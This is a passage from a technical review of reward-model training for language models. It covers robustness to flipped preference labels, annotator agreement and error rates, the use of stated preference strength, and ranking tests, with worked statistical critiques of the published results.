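Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, tested uniform flips instead, using the easier method of swapping labels in existing data. They compared a Bradley-Terry reward model with their own system, PaTaRM, which writes an assessment of an answer against a list of criteria and ends with a score. PaTaRM learns first from examples of such assessments, then from reinforcement learning on preference pairs. They tested both models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 preference pairs.

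With 10 to 20% of the labels flipped, the best accuracy that the Bradley-Terry model reached during training fell steadily, but PaTaRM's was higher than with clean labels. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise stopped PaTaRM from relying on superficial patterns. Chance may also have contributed, because an accuracy near 85% on about 3,000 test pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.65 percentage points, and taking the best point on a fluctuating curve favours lucky results.

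With 50% of the labels flipped, the Bradley-Terry model fell to chance. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered.

Flipping each label with 50% probability makes it equally likely to favor either answer, regardless of which is better, so PaTaRM cannot have learned the correct order from those labels. Neither more labels nor a better loss could recover the order. A method that still orders pairs correctly must use other information, such as knowledge from pretraining, earlier training on clean examples, or a clean test set used to decide when to stop training.

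PaTaRM started with a great deal of such knowledge. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, already scored 78.1% on RewardBench when asked to judge answers. Training with clean labels raised this to 84.3%, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data reached 86.3%. The Bradley-Terry model also started from a pretrained language model, but its last layer was replaced with a new one that outputs a score, so it had to learn from the labels how to turn its knowledge into a ranking.

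Jian and colleagues report that a standard generative reward model, which compares two answers directly, also collapsed when 50% of the labels were flipped, so prior knowledge alone does not explain PaTaRM's recovery. They credit this recovery partly to ranking ability from its earlier fine-tuning and partly to its training rule, which averages several assessments of each answer. Averaging reduces random variation in the model's own judgements, but it cannot restore information that the labels lack.

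The training rule may also help in another way. Let $m$ be the score that PaTaRM gives an answer minus the average score that it gives the other answer in the pair. An assessment earns a reward of $f(|m|)$ if the sign of $m$ agrees with the label, and nothing otherwise. If the answer really is the better one and labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the average reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f(|m|) \ \text{ if } m > 0, \qquad\qquad \varepsilon\,f(|m|) \ \text{ if } m < 0$$

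With 20% of labels flipped, the average reward for a correct ordering is four times that for a wrong one with the same score difference. With 50% flipped, the two rewards are equal. But in one version of PaTaRM, the reward $f$ for matching the label is 1.2 for score differences up to 2 and 1.4 for larger ones. At 50% flips, the average reward is therefore 0.6 for a narrow difference and 0.7 for a wide one, whichever answer scores higher. Training thus rewards PaTaRM for widening existing differences, most of which favor the better answer at the start. Cross-entropy training, by contrast, tends to erase any ranking the model had, because its expected loss at 50% flips is lowest when all scores are equal.

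### Flips that depend on length

Cho and colleagues tested both random flips and flips that follow a feature. Their method, GAPO, trains a language model directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. It uses the probability the model gives an answer as that answer's implied score, and the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. At each training step, GAPO tests the small parameter change that most reduces the average margin in the current batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most.

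The first experiment trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF data with some labels flipped and measured how many test pairs the model's implied scores ordered correctly. One set of runs used random flips, and the other flipped pairs selected by length so that the labels favoured shorter answers. GAPO was the most accurate method at every flip rate in both sets. Its accuracy fell gradually under the length-dependent flips, without the drop below plain DPO described earlier for Dr. DPO.

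How GAPO scores answers may explain part of this result. DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so length can affect its scores directly. GAPO averages them, which makes it harder to learn a simple preference for short answers. The weighting of pairs may also have helped, but the comparison with DPO doesn't separate the two effects.

In the second experiment, Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on another data set, UltraFeedback, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. They measured how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, adjusting for length. SimPO uses the same averaged scores as GAPO but doesn't reduce the weight of unstable pairs.

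| Method | Clean labels | 20% flips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 25.1% | −7.0 |
| Dr. DPO | not reported | 27.4% | – |
| GAPO | 35.7% | 27.8% | −7.9 |

GAPO has the highest win rate with noisy labels, but it also had a higher win rate than SimPO with clean ones, and the flips lowered its win rate slightly more than SimPO's. Without the adjustment for length, SimPO lost more than GAPO, 10.2 points compared with 8.8. GAPO's lead of 0.4 points over Dr. DPO in the table is also smaller than the standard deviation of 0.7 points across three further runs of GAPO with clean labels.

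With 20% random flips, GAPO gave flipped pairs 16.9% less weight on average than clean ones by the end of the first pass through the data. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% were flipped, compared with 16.9% among the fifth with the highest weights. GAPO therefore detects some of the flipped labels without being given the flip rate. The reduction in weight has a modest effect, equivalent to lowering the flip rate from 20% to about 17%.

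### What a test of corrected losses has to control

Comparisons with Dr. DPO don't test the corrected loss for uniform flips, because Dr. DPO doesn't use it. Cho and colleagues call the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues a form of label smoothing, but label smoothing has the opposite effect, as shown earlier.

A fair test would train the same reward model on the same flipped labels with plain, corrected and smoothed cross-entropy. It would also have to tune the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each loss. Early in training, when all scores are close to zero, a label pulls on the score difference with these strengths:

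| Loss | Pull at equal scores | With $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | $\tfrac12$ | 0.50 |
| Corrected for flips at rate $\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.83 |
| Smoothed by $\alpha$ | $\tfrac12\,(1-2\alpha)$ | 0.30 |

While the scores are still small, correcting the loss for 20% flipped labels has the same effect as raising the learning rate by two thirds, and smoothing the labels by 20% has the same effect as cutting it by 40%. Researchers who use only one fixed learning rate could therefore mistake faster or slower training for resistance to noise. Some optimisers cancel this difference by rescaling each step, and the standard, corrected and smoothed losses then differ only once the scores have grown.

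When all pairs are compared equally often and every answer has its own free score, the correction restores the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. A test that only counts correctly ordered pairs would therefore show no benefit, even if the correction worked perfectly. To detect a benefit, the test would need to measure the gaps as well, or use uneven comparisons, where flipped labels can reverse the order.

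### Average results conceal the size of the gap

None of these noise experiments reports separately how often the trained model reverses pairs with small gaps and pairs with large gaps. Sun and colleagues and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* have a gold score for every answer, but they report the average quality of the chosen answers instead. Sun and colleagues also chart how performance relates to the average gap in the training pairs, but the chart doesn't show reversals in the learned ranking. Jian and colleagues and Cho and colleagues flipped labels in existing data sets, so they didn't know the gaps. Jian and colleagues give results at three levels of difficulty on another benchmark, but only for models trained on unflipped labels.

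Two very different reward models can produce the same average gain in true score when used to choose among answers. Suppose the true scores for each prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so the best of 500 answers scores 3.04 above the mean on average. The first reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true scores, and the rest of their variation is random. The second ranks the answers perfectly for 85% of prompts and exactly backwards for the other 15%. With either model, the top-ranked of 500 answers has a true score 2.13 above the mean on average.

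| Gap | Reversed by the first model | Reversed by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 15% |
| 1 | 24% | 15% |
| 3 | 2% | 15% |

The first model makes errors mostly on close pairs, as Li and colleagues expect, while the second is just as likely to reverse a pair with an obvious gap. In the studies with gold scores, sorting the test pairs by gap and counting the reversals in each band could distinguish the two models.

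## Evidence from human labels on errors and gaps

The theory in the earlier sections mostly assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the gap between two answers grows. Nobody can check this directly, because the true scores are unobservable. Labelling each pair many times would at least show what share of people prefer each answer. But *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating this share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels on a typical contested pair, depending on the confidence required. The preference datasets discussed here have one to five labels per pair.

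Researchers therefore rely on stand-ins for the error rate or the gap, all of which reflect other things too.

| Stand-in | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | How often two people prefer the same answer | Different tastes, shared biases |
| Repeat labels | How often one person makes the same choice again | Fixed biases, changes of mind |
| Stated strength | Whether an annotator calls an answer "slightly" or "much" better | How each person uses the scale |
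| Response time | How quickly an annotator chooses | Reading speed, length of the answers |
| Expert or verified labels | How often ordinary labels match them | The experts' own mistakes and tastes |

### Seventy percent agreement does not mean 30% error

Suppose two annotators prefer the same answer on 70% of pairs, and one answer in each pair really is better. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreements add only 15 percentage points to their average error rate. The rest comes from pairs on which both are wrong. If each annotator errs independently with the same probability $e$ on every pair, then

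$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.7$$

which gives $e = 0.184$. The error rate is about 18%, and both annotators are wrong on 3.4% of pairs.

The result changes if some pairs are harder than others. If annotators guess at random on 60% of pairs and never err on the rest, they also agree 70% of the time, but their average error rate is 30%. At 70% agreement, the average error rate can range from 18% to 30% for independent annotators who are right at least half the time on every pair. Under the logistic link with normally distributed gaps, it is about 22%.

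The error rate can exceed 30% if annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because they then also agree on wrong labels. Annotators who want different things from an answer can disagree and both be right, so the error rate can also be zero.

### Agreement before and after filtering

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between annotators using all the labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators who could also call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the paper used the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that annotator's preference.

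Weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements most.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a successor to HelpSteer2. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions helped label its 40,476 pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. But before calculating kappa, the researchers kept only the three labels that agreed best on each pair, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points.

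This filter would produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three annotators chose among the six options at random, 28% of pairs would pass the filter, and the kappa for those pairs would be about 0.83. The real labels may be far better than random, but a kappa of 0.890 after filtering is little evidence of that.

The filter also removes nearly all disagreement from the training data. Three labels within 2 points of each other can favour opposite answers only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then a third of a point from zero, which rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues don't train reward models on ties. So the three labels for every remaining pair favour the same answer, even if the discarded labels favoured the other one.

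### Disagreement without error

Zhang and colleagues say a pair has diverging preferences when annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers classified the causes in samples of these pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
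| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators can reasonably prefer either. However, a difference in length doesn't rule out a mistake, because an annotator may prefer a long answer without noticing an error in it. The researchers also had to judge the causes of disagreement themselves, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

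If the disagreements reflect taste, discarding the minority's labels loses information about what people want. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead turns the votes into a soft label, counting each tie as half a vote for each answer. If three annotators prefer one answer and the fourth prefers the other, the label is 0.75. Cross-entropy on this label equals the average cross-entropy on the four separate votes.

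Zhang and colleagues found that even when they trained Bradley-Terry models on every annotator's label, the models gave similar score differences to pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer.

Experts and ordinary annotators may also disagree. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

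That figure alone doesn't show that experts judge differently from crowdworkers. If all four annotators had the 18% error rate calculated above, random errors would also produce opposite winners on 9.2% of such pairs, though the comparison is rough because Jha's pairs include ties. Jha also found that three language models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. The groups may have different standards, or the experts' labels may be noisier. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of all pairs, including pairs where only one of them chose a tie.

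### Whether people err less on wide gaps

When the same person labels a pair twice, differences between people's tastes can't explain any disagreement between the two labels. In a study from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

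Labelers preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". If every change was a reversal and errors were independent, these figures would imply error rates of 15% and 29%. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but there were only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones. The gap of 15 percentage points between the agreement rates has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

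*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that each annotator gave on similar prompts in two larger datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. It counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent, and found that such inconsistency was typical of annotators, not confined to a few unreliable ones. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since the prompts were not identical.

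*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ran a larger test of stated strength on HelpSteer3. It withheld one annotator's label on each pair and checked whether that label favoured the same answer as the other annotators did. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32) when the other annotators stated strong preferences than when they stated weak ones.

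The filter alone could produce this difference. If the test used only the labels that passed it, a withheld label could favour the other answer only when all the remaining labels were −1 or 1. If one of them were −2, a label of 1 would be 3 points away, and Wang and colleagues would have dropped the pair. Agreement would then be 100% for all but the weakest preferences, whether or not people err less on wide gaps. Testing whether they do would require the unfiltered labels.

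Lin and colleagues estimated the gap with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in each of 512 pairs from the model's training data 12 times, and sorted the pairs into fifths by the difference between the reward model's two scores. In the fifth with the widest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half the pairs and matched the human labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest differences, its 12 verdicts agreed on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the human labels less than half the time.

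This is the clearest trend among these tests, but it doesn't isolate human error. The reward model learned to score answers from the same human labels, and GPT-4 may rely on the same superficial features as the reward model and the annotators. A pair might then have a large score difference and consistent labels because one answer is longer, even if the other is better.

Jha found no such trend when measuring the gap by the difference in quality between the two language models that wrote the answers. The majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of pairs from the middle group and 51.4% of pairs from the most unequal models. However, the six models' win rates spanned only about 20 percentage points, and a better model can write the worse answer to a particular prompt. Experts also split their votes on half of the pairs,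 and the majority label for those pairs depended on Jha's tie-breaking rule. This result is therefore weak evidence that errors are unrelated to the gap between answers.

The shape of the annotator accuracy curve is even less certain. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not repeat 26% of their "much better" choices. If those pairs had wide gaps, the error rate may level off above zero as gaps widen, as it does with uniform flips. But the participants may have changed their minds, or used "much better" for pairs whose answers were close.

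### Length, position and difficulty

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preference labels often favour longer answers overall, but their own examples show that individuals differ in how much detail they want. If annotators differ in this way, averaging their labels partly cancels out their preferences about length, but a preference that most of them share remains.

The order in which annotators see the answers may also matter. In MultiPref, the second answer wins about 64% of the comparisons that are not ties, 1.78 times as often as the first. Annotators may favour the second position, or the better models' answers may appear there more often. Wang and colleagues find almost no such imbalance in HelpSteer3, where the average preference is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

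Some mistakes are hard to see even when the gap in quality between two responses is wide. A proof with one false step may be worthless, yet look almost the same as a correct one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that annotators may lack the expertise to judge mathematics and code, and considers language models more reliable there. For such pairs, annotators' accuracy depends more on how easy the difference is to see than on how much it matters.

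The Skywork researchers also relabelled a set of pairs whose labels people had already verified. Annotators without language-model tools matched the verified labels 76 to 81% of the time. A method that combined a language model, human guidance and retrieved examples matched them 84 to 93% of the time. Not all the mismatches are mistakes, because the researchers often found pairs ambiguous or subjective even after careful study.

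### Training on stated strength

Developers have used stated strength in several ways. As Afsharrad and colleagues describe, the developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, experimented with a required margin in the cross-entropy loss:

$$-\log \sigma(m - M)$$

Here $m$ is the learned score difference in favour of the preferred answer. The margin $M$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At $m = 3$, the gradient pushing the scores apart still has size 0.5 for a "significantly better" label, compared with 0.05 without the margin. For HelpSteer2, researchers instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which has the same effect as repeating the stronger labels.

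Both methods assume that developers know how much more a strong label should count than a weak one. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3's developers collected labels at four levels of strength but treated the top two as equal and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues turn each level into a soft label between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. They assume the average label on a pair equals the probability $p$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. The expected cross-entropy is then the same as with ordinary 0/1 labels. Finer labels therefore reduce chance variation, but they don't change the population minimiser or correct any reversals in it.

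For example, suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. Ordinary labels then have a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If annotators instead choose "better" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, with a tie counted as 0.5, the average label is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, labels that allow ties never increase a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

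They tested this with simulated labels, using a strong reward model to supply the preference probabilities. They then trained two small language models on labels ranging from coarse to fine. The table gives the two models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
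| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under 1 percentage point. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of pairs, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's almost unchanged.

The simulation guarantees that the average label is correct, but the average of real strength labels may not be. If everyone finds the same answer slightly better, $p$ is 1, while the average label is 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Annotators would then have to estimate other people's opinions as well as form their own.

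Annotators may also use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another, who judged the multilingual pairs, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar answers.

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid fixed numbers by learning where one level ends and the next begins. Each level $k$ has a threshold $\zeta_k$, and the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer at level $k$ or stronger is

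$$\sigma(m - \zeta_k)$$

where $m$ is now the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a score difference of 2, the model predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. The remaining 18% are ties or preferences for the other answer. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together, with a penalty that stops the thresholds from growing without limit.

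The researchers trained three language models on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and evaluated them on two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons in total. The version with the same thresholds in both directions had the best overall accuracy in seven comparisons. In the other five, a method with fixed numbers or another version of their method did better. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the stated preference strength to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for thresholds fitted to already trained reward models.

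The learned thresholds also handled consistent misuse of the scale. When the researchers shifted some or all of the training labels by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But the model still uses one set of thresholds for all annotators, even if they use the scale differently.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

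*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference-strength signals, such as response times, and only among comparable labels. If one annotator chose between two answers in 1.2 seconds and between two others in 2.3 seconds, the first preference was probably stronger. Another annotator might take longer simply because they read more slowly, so ResponseRank compares times within one annotator's labels.

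The method sorts a set of comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to give this order a high probability. With two comparisons, let $m_1$ be the score difference in favour of the preferred answer in the stronger one, and $m_2$ the same for the weaker one. The probability of the order is

$$\frac{e^{m_1}}{e^{m_1} + e^{m_2} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{m_2}}{e^{m_2} + 1}$$

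The first fraction is the probability that the stronger comparison comes first, and the second is the probability that the weaker one beats the imaginary comparison. If $m_1$ is 2 and $m_2$ is 1, the loss is 0.72. Swapping the two differences raises the loss to 1.53, while ordinary cross-entropy is 0.44 in both cases. For a single comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and response times, where it matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% as much data. They then trained reward models on MultiPref with three signals of preference strength and measured their accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 runs.

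Agreement among the four annotators was the best signal, raising accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. With this signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final accuracy of Bradley-Terry training. But measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so using fewer pairs may not mean using fewer labels. Training Bradley-Terry models on soft labels from the same votes would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking method.

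Stated preference strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to noise in people's reports of their preferences and to too few labels of different strengths to rank against each other.

Response time performed poorly. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded time included much more than choosing between two answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest testing response time again on datasets where annotators only choose the better answer.

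## Trained reward models tested on rankings within a group

Rank consistency concerns the order of a whole group, so testing it means comparing a trained reward model's ranking of a group of answers with people's ranking of the same answers. Li and colleagues ran such a test on HUMOR, the meme-caption system whose rank-consistency proposition and noise bound appeared in earlier sections.

### Five groups of memes

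Li and colleagues used five meme templates with 10 to 15 candidate memes each. They recruited 100 annotators, who saw three memes at a time and picked the one they liked most and the one they liked least. These two choices rank all three memes. Li and colleagues then combined the annotators' choices into one ranking per template.

They then fine-tuned three vision-language models on HUMOR's training pairs and compared each model's rankings with the human ones before and after fine-tuning. The table gives Kendall's tau and also shows the averages over the five templates as shares of reversed pairs. A tau of 0.78 means that $(1-0.78)/2$, or 11%, of pairs are in the wrong order.

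| Base model | Tau before | Tau after | Reversed pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-VL-8B | 0.05 to 0.29 | 0.77 to 0.78 | 43%, 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.10 to 0.47 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 39%, 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −0.02 to 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.47 | 43%, 35% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on four templates, but its score on the third fell from 0.47 to 0.42. In a group of ten memes, that drop amounts to one more reversed pair out of 45.

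The groups are so small that most of these changes are hard to tell from chance. If a model ordered ten memes at random, its tau would have a standard deviation of 0.25 and would be at least as far from zero as 0.47 about 7% of the time. Keye-VL's 0.78 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times, so it clearly learned something about each of the five groups. It is much less certain that it would do as well on other templates, because five groups provide only five observations of how performance varies across templates. Li and colleagues tested the caption writer, but not the reward model, on 20 templates that were absent from training.

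Some of the comparisons before and after fine-tuning also seem to use different numbers of memes. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the second template, the tau of 0.28 and p-value of 0.17 reported before fine-tuning fit a group of 15 memes. The tau of 0.56 and p-value of 0.03 reported afterward fit a group of 10, because with 15 memes a tau of 0.56 would have a p-value below 0.01.

Keye-VL's results are also unusually uniform, with a tau that varied by only 0.01. In a separate test, nine people and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked six memes for each of five images, and their average tau was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between images. The paper describes the human rankings as a benchmark for both training and evaluation, so some of the ranked memes may have influenced training. If they did, 0.78 overstates how well the model ranks new memes.

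The human ranking also contains chance errors. If it reversed 10% of pairs relative to the true scores, a perfect reward model would reach a tau of only 0.80.

### Why the base model matters

The rank-consistency theorem requires a scorer that can express the true preference probabilities. All three models were trained on the same kind of pairs and given the same kind of test, but one reversed about a third as many pairs as the others. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

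The memes each model ranked higher suggest a reason. For a picture of a panda holding a cup, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked captions containing the word "coffee" higher. Keye-VL ranked captions that treated the panda as a tired office worker higher, which was closer to what people found funny. If a model's features record the cup but not the tiredness, the model may be unable to distinguish two captions even though most people prefer one of them, and more labels on such pairs cannot fix this.

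Fine-tuning could change those features. However, Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and gave all three models the same learning rate. Qwen's lower scores may therefore reflect training that fell short of the minimum loss as well as a limit on what the model can represent. Training the Qwen models more fully, or at several learning rates, would help separate the two explanations.

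### What adding up wins can change

HUMOR ranks memes by adding up each one's predicted wins in pairwise comparisons. If the model gives each meme a single score and the totals include every pair, this produces the same order as ranking the memes by score.

HUMOR's equations describe such a model, but its published prompt shows the model two memes together and asks which is better. The answers for different pairs may therefore not fit one set of scores. Suppose the model gives meme A a 55% chance of beating meme B and a 60% chance of beating meme C, but gives B a 95% chance of beating C. Adding each meme's chances of winning gives 1.15 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.45 for C. B ranks first, although the model gives A the better chance when it compares A and B directly.

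Adding up wins can also average out a joint judge's mistakes, mainly on memes that are far apart in the ranking. Suppose a judge picks the better of two memes 70% of the time, independently for each pair in a group of ten. Ranking by wins lowers the overall share of reversed pairs from 30% to about 26%. The chance of reversing the best and worst memes falls to about 4%, because the best usually beats the eight in between and the worst usually loses to them. The chance of reversing two neighbours in the true ranking rises to about 42%, because they have the same expected record against the other eight memes and chance differences in those records often outweigh their direct comparison. A reward model of this kind would reverse mostly close pairs even if its individual judgements were no more accurate on memes far apart in the ranking than on close ones.

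To correct for memes with few comparisons, the paper's algorithm can optionally add a constant $\alpha$ to both the win total and the number of opponents before dividing. This is meant to prevent overconfident ranks, but it pulls every average towards 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a meme with one comparison and a 50% chance of winning it gets 0.75, while a meme that averages 60% over nine comparisons gets 0.64. Adding $\alpha/2$ to the win total instead would pull the averages towards one half and keep these two memes in the right order, at 0.50 and 0.59.

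### How far apart the model scores a reversed pair

Kendall's tau counts a reversal the same whether the two answers are nearly equal or very different. Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the size of each reversal by its error margin, which is the worse answer's score minus the better answer's. They compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with their ordinal method, which learns from stated strength of preference. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B, learned from HelpSteer2 and ranked the answer pairs in RewardBench.

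| | Bradley-Terry | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 433 | 282 |
| Average error margin | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest error margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |

The drop in reversed pairs does not depend on the units of the scores, and it is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test pairs. However, the comparison uses only one trained model of each kind. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, because 282 errors on about 3,000 pairs would mean 91% accuracy, while the ordinal model's reported accuracy is above 90% in only one of RewardBench's four categories. The error analysis may have used a different checkpoint.

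Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the smaller margins as evidence that their ordinal model errs only on ambiguous pairs, and with low confidence. But the two models' scores are on different scales. The ordinal method penalises large thresholds, and because thresholds and scores grow together, the penalty also keeps the scores small. The Bradley-Terry model had no such penalty. In one run of the ordinal method with the penalty, held-out scores settled at about 0 to 2 for preferred answers and about −1 to −2 for rejected ones. Without the penalty, the scores kept growing throughout training.

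A difference in scale could explain nearly all of the difference in margins. The Bradley-Terry model's average margin is 7.6 times as large as the ordinal model's, and its largest margin is about 8 times as large. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would make the averages equal and reduce its largest margin to about 2.6, without changing any rankings. A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical margin on correctly ordered pairs.

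The raw margins matter if a developer reads them as log-odds. A margin of 3.83 on an error then means 98% confidence in the wrong answer, so the Bradley-Terry model may well be overconfident. But the margin measures only the gap between the learned scores. RewardBench has no true scores, so the model could give a large margin to two responses that are nearly tied in true quality.

RM-Bench, another benchmark in the same paper, shows more clearly which pairs reward models get wrong. The correct answer is written in a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in easy pairs, and in a less elaborate style in hard pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues tested 36 reward models, covering six training methods, three base models and two datasets. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% on easy pairs and from 23% to 54% on hard pairs, where 34 of the 36 models got fewer than half right. Independent random errors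 would not push accuracy this far below one half so consistently. The results fit errors tied to a feature, like the length bias in the earlier calculations, and the ordinal methods did not remove this pattern.

### Training learns some pairs much faster than others

Even if every label is right, a reward model can also rank pairs in the wrong order because of how training proceeds. *When Distance Distracts* (2026) traces one such problem to the internal representations of the two answers in a pair, which are the lists of numbers that the model's last layer uses to compute their scores.

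Suppose the last layer computes $s(a) = w \cdot x(a)$, where $x(a)$ is the representation of answer $a$. If annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and the score difference is $m$, differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives a gradient of size

$$\|\nabla_w \ell\| = \sigma(-m)\,\|x(a) - x(b)\|$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which should drive learning. The second is the distance between the representations, which is unrelated to whether the model ranks the pair correctly. A misranked pair with an error of 0.7 and a distance of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a correctly ranked pair with an error of 0.1 and a distance of 5 contributes 0.5, about seven times as much.

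The effect on the pair's own score difference is stronger still. One step of size $\eta$ changes $m$ by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|x(a)-x(b)\|^2$$

so a pair whose representations are ten times closer together moves a hundredth as far.

Because pairs share weights, a distant pair can push a close one into the wrong order. If each pair had its own parameters, small updates would only delay learning. In an example with two pairs and two features, the preferred answer differs from the rejected one by $(3, 0)$ in the distant pair and by $(-0.1, 0.2)$ in the close pair. Starting from zero weights, the first step is proportional to $(1.45, 0.10)$. This orders the distant pair correctly but reverses the close one, whose score difference is proportional to $-0.125$. With steps of size 0.01, training needs about 570 steps to order the close pair correctly, so a developer who stops earlier gets a model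 that ranks the close pair in the opposite order from its label.

The paper's remedy, NormBT, rescales each pair's update to offset the effect of distance. In the example, simply dividing each update by the distance would order both pairs correctly from the first step. NormBT consistently improved reward models across several language models and datasets. The gain exceeded 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category, which contains many pairs that differ only in detail. The explanation predicts the largest benefit for such pairs.

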